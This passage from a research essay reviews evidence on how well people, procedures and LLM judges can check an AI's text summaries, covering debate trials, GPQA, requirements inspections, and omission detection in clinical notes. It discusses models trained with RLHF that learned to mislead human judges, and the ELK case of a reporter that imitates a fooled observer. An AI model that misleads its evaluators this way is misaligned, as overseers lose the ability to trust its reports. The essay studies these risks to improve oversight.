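Chandna, Fluri and Carroll think that much of this came from faults in the training software, as they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the training examples didn't contain enough to determine the answer, and the model that handed out the rewards never saw the story at all. Under those conditions, training could teach a model to sound right but could hardly teach it to be right. They corrected both faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of learning to mislead disappeared. The first author of the original paper told them that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study hadn't seen the story either. (Those judges did have verified quotes, which the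 reward model didn't.)

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and their criticism doesn't really affect its finding that people accepted far more errors from the trained models. Their criticism does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models. How likely this is for world states depends largely on what the designer rewards. Gao and colleagues rewarded states that led to correct predictions, so convincing a reader did not increase their model's reward. A designer who rewarded states that users rated as clear and trustworthy would take the risk that Wen and colleagues describe.

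### Half an hour on the web

Checking the potassium line requires knowledge that isn't in the log. GPQA, a set of exam questions, gives an idea of how far non-experts get by searching for such knowledge. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original results of Rein and colleagues, in which highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes.

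Guessing would get 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, and they know a share k of the answers, their score is

score = 0.25 + 0.75k

which makes k about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. At half an hour a line, the 400-statement state from earlier would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and most of it would still be unverified.

GPQA is close to a worst case because its questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching. Anyone can look up the normal range for potassium in a few seconds, but a layperson who reads "6.8 mmol/L, which is normal" has no reason to look it up. In GPQA, by contrast, the non-experts knew exactly what they needed to find out.

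Checking more carefully won't fix this either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A layperson who compares the potassium line with the log may carry out the check perfectly, see 6.8 in both places, and still pass a false statement every time.

### Unfamiliar science with an AI adviser

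Recent experiments give AI advice to people who do not know the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Participants recruited online picked one of two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject.

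With two opposing advisers, the share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate, because people corrected themselves only when they heard both sides. The improvement is statistically significant, but random guessing would get 50%, and with roughly 90 people in the debate group, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size, so much of the debate group's apparent advantage comes from its low start.

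The 57.6% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. The experiments differed in many ways, including their subjects, judges and models, but I think differences in the evidence most likely explain the gap.

 

Khan and colleagues let their judges rely on verified quotes from the story, and they warn that without such quotes an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Carro and colleagues' participants could check the arguments only against what they already knew. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that an opponent who exposes a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

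Confidence also predicted accuracy less well on unfamiliar science. Participants who had read both sides and were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges, when given verified quotes, were right 94% of the time at the same level of confidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for two advisers. Its participants judged claims about COVID-19, and debate between two advisers made them more accurate than a single adviser did, whether they accepted the scientific consensus or doubted it. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the advice, confidence rose more with one adviser (20.0%) than with two (9.9%).

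*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, and people most needed help, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Things people have no word for

The concept gap is harder to test, because researchers would need a model with a concept that they lack. The best-known account is a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model could represent the theft even though the predicted video looked normal.

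Suppose researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, using cases where people can confirm the answer. A reporter will do well on those cases whether it translates the AI's knowledge or works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the person is wrong, and in those cases nobody has the right answer to train on.

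Translation is even harder if the AI doesn't divide the world up as people do. If its internal model has something that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", the reporter can look it up. Otherwise the reporter has to build the answer from unfamiliar parts, and it may be easier to learn to imitate a human observer instead.

A sentence can also be true, readable and nearly useless. Suppose that 80% of loaves made from dough in condition 7 collapse, compared with 2% of the rest. All dough in condition 7 is wet, but only a tenth of wet dough is in condition 7. The nearest plain translation is "The dough is wet." A checker who compares that with the log will find it correct. But only about 10% of wet dough collapses, so the translation has turned a strong warning into a weak one. (The numbers are invented.)

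Barker and Leonetti's translator could lose information in this way, because its training sentences covered only what a programmer had thought to describe.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for methods that would work even in the worst case, so their argument shows that translation could fail, not that it usually will. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. If he's right, an AI that predicts what happens in kitchens well will have something close to our concept of a fridge. A simpler objection, when the state is text, is that an LLM learned its words from people and has to write the state in those words.

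That last objection is weaker than it looks. If only another model has to understand a model's words, it can give ordinary words meanings that people wouldn't recognize. In Gao and colleagues' system, the decoder could in principle learn that "raw" next to "onion" predicts something no cook would infer, and training would reward both models for it. Nothing in their examples suggests that this happened.

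People can also learn new concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and looked for ones missing from human games. They showed example positions to four grandmasters, who afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves. This is evidence that a machine can have concepts that experts lack, and that experts can learn some of them. But only four grandmasters took part, and they learned by studying positions, which takes far longer than reading a line of text.

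The concept gap is probably rare for a kitchen or an accounting ledger. It seems more likely when a system translates its state from numbers into words, or when it predicts something that experts describe poorly, such as the course of an illness.

### Whether experts escape the problem

An expert would catch the potassium error immediately. GPQA's experts did far better than its non-experts on the same questions, but still got about a third of them wrong. Readers who know a subject may also fail to use that knowledge. The Moses illusion barely shrank when Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded the questions whose answers people didn't know.

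Cantor and Marsh tested real expertise in *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion* (2017). They gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, some with a false assumption built in. One question asked in which American state the forty-niners had searched for oil, when in fact they searched for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other one. They still missed some, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined, so they can't just have skipped it. Cantor and Marsh attribute this to people often judging a statement by whether it seems about right instead of retrieving the fact. On this account, an expert can miss the error about oil because the question resembles the many sentences they have read about the gold rush.

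The same could happen with a patient's state. A line such as "The patient is taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation" describes a very common treatment, so a cardiologist may read past it even though the log shows that the patient switched to another drug last week. A layperson with the log open has to look up every word and might find the mismatch. We don't know whether that ever outweighs the expert's advantage, because none of these experiments gave experts and novices the same long record together with its log. Wen and colleagues list the lack of more and less capable evaluators as a limitation of their study.

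Experts can also be misled by wrong answers that a model states confidently, as the physicians who followed ChatGPT's wrong advice were. Their expertise also covers only part of many problems. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that hard tasks often cross the boundaries between fields, so no single specialist can supply the right answer. A specialist can often still rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist might be sure that a patient's breathlessness doesn't come from the heart without being able to confirm that it comes from the lungs. Checking a world state that spans several fields may therefore require several experts, each of whom can strike out false lines in their own field but leaves the rest unconfirmed.

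Some of the skill of judging has little to do with knowing the subject. None of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had access to the story, yet the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the top half were right at least 90% of the time. Each judge saw few debates, so luck may explain part of this. But many of the other judges' mistakes would have happened even if they had known the subject. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest adviser, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either adviser could answer the other.

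## Trials of formats, procedures and tools that help the checker

Many of the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates made mistakes because of how they read. A better procedure, a clearer layout or a second reader might prevent such mistakes without anyone having to learn the subject. Each of these aids takes over part of the checker's work, but can also introduce errors that the checker wouldn't have made alone.

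### Assigned questions

Software engineers have been checking long documents in plain language for decades. Before programmers start work, reviewers search for faults in the requirements specification, which describes what the software must do. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of doing this. Some reviewers had no guidance, some had a checklist of general points, and the rest followed "scenarios". Each scenario was a set of specific questions about one kind of fault, and each member of a team had a different one. To answer one question, the reader had to find every data item in the overview and check that the interfaces section listed it too.

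The 48 reviewers were graduate students in computer science, working in teams of three. Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the other teams. Readers with scenarios found more of the faults their questions targeted, and no fewer of the rest. Readers with the checklist did no better than readers with no guidance. The teams also met to pool their findings, but the meetings produced no net gain. The new faults they noticed there only made up for faults that one member had found and the team failed to report.

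Checklists may have failed because they mostly leave the reader to decide what to look for and where, whereas scenarios specify both. A reader can answer "Is this item in that section?" by reading the section, but "Is anything missing?" doesn't identify anything specific to check.

Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and again found scenarios best. But Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) found no significant advantage for scenarios, and neither did Sandahl and colleagues (1998) in a test of 24 undergraduates. In Sandahl's study, the detection rate seemed to depend more on the specification than on the reading method. Both experiments were small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but they make it hard to treat the original result as settled. They also suggest that a clearer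 document may help more than a better reading method.

Assigned questions could also make readers miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. The 1995 experiment found no sign of this, although its questions covered common kinds of fault. Someone also has to write the questions and pay several people to read. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) noted in *A Review of Software Inspections* that everyone agreed inspections were effective, but that their economics were uncertain.

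The reviewers had no log to consult, so they could only compare the specification with itself and with their own idea of what the software should do. Questions about a world state could direct the reader to the log. "For each object the player has touched, what is the latest log entry about it, and does the state match it?" would catch the onion that the state still lists as raw. "For each container the player has opened, does the state list the contents?" would catch the missing cheese. Nobody appears to have tried such questions on world states.

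### Layouts that show a gap

The reader needs fewer questions if the state has a place for every fact it is expected to contain. A structured record might have a "contents" entry for each container, and the fridge's entry would be visibly empty. In prose, the sentence about the cheese would just be missing. Li and colleagues call structured states easier to verify, but this is a description of the format, not a result from a trial with readers.

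There is better evidence that visible gaps help machines. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 LLMs a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%.

The researchers then inserted stray lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. The three models they tested this way scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software changes, far higher than when they had to find deleted lines. When the researchers marked each place where a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

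Fu and colleagues think the cause is the attention mechanism, the part of an LLM that selects which words to draw on, because a deleted line leaves no words to select. The models are more than a year old, and an ordinary file-comparison program would do the task perfectly, so their scores matter less than the difference between their results on insertions and deletions. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may miss omissions in states that are nearly complete.

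An empty entry in a structured state resembles the marker in this experiment and may well help people for the same reason, but the experiment had no human readers. The format also introduces errors of its own. A missing fact becomes harder to notice if the schema has no slot for it, and an empty "contents" entry could mean either that the fridge is empty or that nobody has looked. An LLM that is required to fill in every entry may make something up.

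### Links to the source

A link from each statement to a log entry saves the checker from searching for evidence. Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. They had an LLM write text from structured data and link each value to the field it came from, so that a reader could see the original value beside the text. According to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the researchers worked, people verified the text about 20% faster with these links.

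A 20% saving would cut the source check of the 400-statement state from 6 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The saving might be larger with a long log, because finding the right entry takes up more of the time. However, a link to an outdated entry could make a stale statement look well supported, and Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests that an apparent source can be persuasive.

Links don't directly help a checker find omissions, because a missing statement has no link. A program could list the log entries that no statement cites, but it would still miss the missing statement about the cheese. The entry for step 3 records both that the player opened the fridge and that there was cheese inside. "The fridge is open" would cite step 3, so the program would treat the entry as covered. To catch this omission, the program would have to track separate facts instead of log entries.

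### Asking a model to find omissions

Fox and colleagues tested whether LLMs can find missing facts in clinical notes. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted fault. In 293 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact established in the consultation transcript. In another 202, it contained an added or altered detail. Each LLM judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the other note in the pair, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

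The researchers tried eight versions of the judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score out of 10. Some used a single answer, and others combined eight. The versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered details, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

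Even those omission scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because they rely on comparing a note with a complete version of it, which nobody checking a real note has. On single notes, the judges that answered yes or no about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The judges that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind.

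Telling the judge to be more careful mostly made it flag more texts, whether or not they were faulty. In one test, Fox and colleagues added an instruction about completeness to a judge's prompt and ran the judge on MEDEC texts, whose errors are false details, not omissions. The judge flagged more of the faulty texts (96.8% instead of 87.8%) but also many more of the sound ones (72.9% instead of 52.8%). In signal detection terms, the instruction shifted the judge's criterion for flagging a text without improving its sensitivity, which is its ability to tell faulty texts from sound ones.

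### One allergy, step by step

What did help was to stop asking whether anything was missing. Suppose that a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note leaves it out. The researchers' pipeline, a chain of LLM calls, would handle the allergy like this:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the facts it establishes, about 39 per note. The list includes the allergy. This model never sees the note, so a gap in the note can't influence the list.
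2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note. It reports that the clindamycin allergy is absent, and another call checks the note again for anything reported absent.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The flag names the allergy.

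In a test on part of the collection, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. A more obvious approach, flagging notes that contain too few of the listed facts, caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. Losing one fact in 38 barely changes the share of listed facts a note contains, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

A second method does everything in one prompt. A program that searches for better prompts wrote it, and it tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt worked poorly at first because the judge had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let the judge reason at length, this method became the best detector in the study. The judge gives the note a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

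| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes or no, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 | A verdict |
| Open question, hand-written prompt with examples | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 | A score and comments |
| Pipeline with a fact list | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its grade |
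| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

The price in the last row appears to cover one run, but the detection rate counts notes that at least two of three runs flagged.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 25 of the incomplete notes and 24 of the 900 complete ones. The single prompt would flag about 37 incomplete notes and 56 complete ones. Someone who read only the flagged notes would save a lot of time but miss most of the omissions. The pipeline's false alarms would also be quicker to dismiss, because looking for one named fact takes less time than rereading a note to find out why it scored 9.

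Most of the improvement came from having the judge assess each fact separately. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the fact list but still asked for one overall score, its ability to pick out the flawed twin rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 when the judge gave a verdict on each fact. Porter, Votta and Basili had similarly found that specific questions helped human readers, while a general checklist didn't.

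### Facts that survive somewhere else

The pipeline checks whether a fact appears anywhere in the note, so it can miss an omission from a particular section. Suppose the note's allergy list omits clindamycin, but the treatment plan mentions that the patient can't take it because of an allergy. The judge finds the fact in the plan and correctly reports that it is present, but a doctor who reads only the allergy list will be misled.

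In 57 of the collection's omissions, the main statement was missing but a full restatement remained. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the single prompt flagged four. The researchers built 61 such pairs in total, and in 55 of them the surviving statement was under a different heading. They suggest checking each section separately. A world state that a program reads entry by entry would also need separate checks.

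Judging by coverage also makes a method worse at finding false statements. The pipeline's coverage score identified the note with an added or altered detail only 66% of the time, well below all eight ordinary judges. An invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the note, so coverage stays high. A designer who used a fact list to find omissions would need another check for false statements.

Both methods also performed differently on 261 real notes from commercial AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the constructed ones did, and some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit hadn't counted. After the researchers chose a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the faulty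 notes and 5.2% of the others. Anyone using these methods on world states would have to reset the threshold with their own examples.

### How far to trust these results

Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, since they carried out the study at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They also designed the pipeline they recommend. A physician who was one of the authors reviewed ten disagreements that the researchers selected, and sided with the pipeline in all ten without knowing which verdict came from which method. No outside clinician reviewed the judges' decisions. The researchers disclose these interests and have released the test notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results.

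The test might also favour the pipeline, because they built the test by listing facts from transcripts, as the pipeline does. They reply that a simpler fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model making the list, scored about the same as the pipeline at picking out the flawed twin. This makes it less likely that the benefit comes from one set of prompts, but it doesn't show that a clinician would consider the same facts missing.

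The pipeline's advantage may also shrink as models improve. With a Gemini model as the judge, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the notes with an omission and an ordinary judge caught 16.5%, both with false alarms on 2.1% of complete notes. The gap was much smaller than with the main judge model. The Gemini judge was still far worse at detecting omissions than added or altered details.

### Critiques and invented faults

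In critique, an LLM proposes faults and the checker decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The models used in both systems are now outdated, but this division of labour is still common.

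A language model's review can sound thorough and still miss most of a paper's errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning conference submissions, leaving the evidence that contradicted each error elsewhere in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results gave 2.25. Two open models reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%.

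To find these errors, a reviewer had to connect statements that were far apart, as with the onion that is in two places at once. Given only the text, one model detected 36% of the numerical contradictions and the other detected 1%. Neither detected when a paper stated a trend backwards, such as accuracy falling with depth when the tables showed it rising. Stronger models might do much better, since neither of these was close to the best available in 2026.

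Half of the reviews written without access to the figures included made-up descriptions of them, although the instructions on the form were to write "not assessable". A critic of a world state would make the same error if it commented on log entries it had never seen. Alharbi doesn't report how often the models complained about sound passages, so it is unclear whether the cross-checking instruction also led to more false complaints.

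Other trials did check whether the reported errors were real. In the study of recorded dialogues described earlier, researchers confirmed most of the errors that an LLM judge reported in one record of the speakers' beliefs, but only about half of those it reported in another record of the same conversation.

In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues tried to filter out bad error reports. An LLM reported 13,678 possible errors in 565 clinical notes and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two reviewing models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. The filter seems precise. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in one sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another.

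But the same two people also checked 13 errors that the reviewers had rejected, and judged all of them to be genuine. These came from rejections that the reviewers had rated as important, so they aren't typical of all the rejections. Still, the filter had discarded real faults along with whatever the first model had invented. The reviewers' instructions were to reject a complaint if the fault was too minor or followed a normal convention of note-writing, so whether the filter was too strict depends on how much those faults matter.

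### Which facts matter

The pipeline's performance also depends on which facts count. Its rule counts only critical facts, those whose loss could change a patient's care or create a safety risk. When Fox and colleagues also included "supporting" facts, which make a note more complete but probably wouldn't change what happens next, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%. But the rule then flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

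LLMs don't reliably agree on which details are critical and which are supporting. When two successive versions of one model graded 171 details without a rubric, their agreement was low (the kappa of 0.177 mentioned earlier). The disagreement was mostly in one direction, as one version graded 37 details as critical out of 52 that the other graded as supporting.

The researchers then wrote a rubric for grading each detail. A detail is critical if getting it wrong in the note would make a competent doctor act differently or would remove a safeguard. It is supporting if the error would do neither but would seriously weaken the note as a record. A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower.

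The higher kappa with the rubric (0.662) came from two models made by different companies, which graded 683 details instead of 171. In the earlier run, the researchers also matched details from separately written fact lists, and imperfect matches caused some of the disagreement. With the rubric and that harder design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the rubric, though less than the headline figures imply.

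Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right, because two models that follow the same overcautious rule will agree and still raise too many alarms. One model graded 64% of 472 details as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. An independent clinician who used the rubric matched the existing grade on nine of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

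An LLM can apply a rubric to thousands of facts, but a person first has to decide what the record is for. For the kitchen agent, the test might be whether losing a fact would change the next action. "The stove is off" might hardly matter while the agent is chopping an onion, but it becomes one of the most important lines in the state if the agent's next task is to leave the house. An LLM using a rubric written only for cooking would still grade it as minor.
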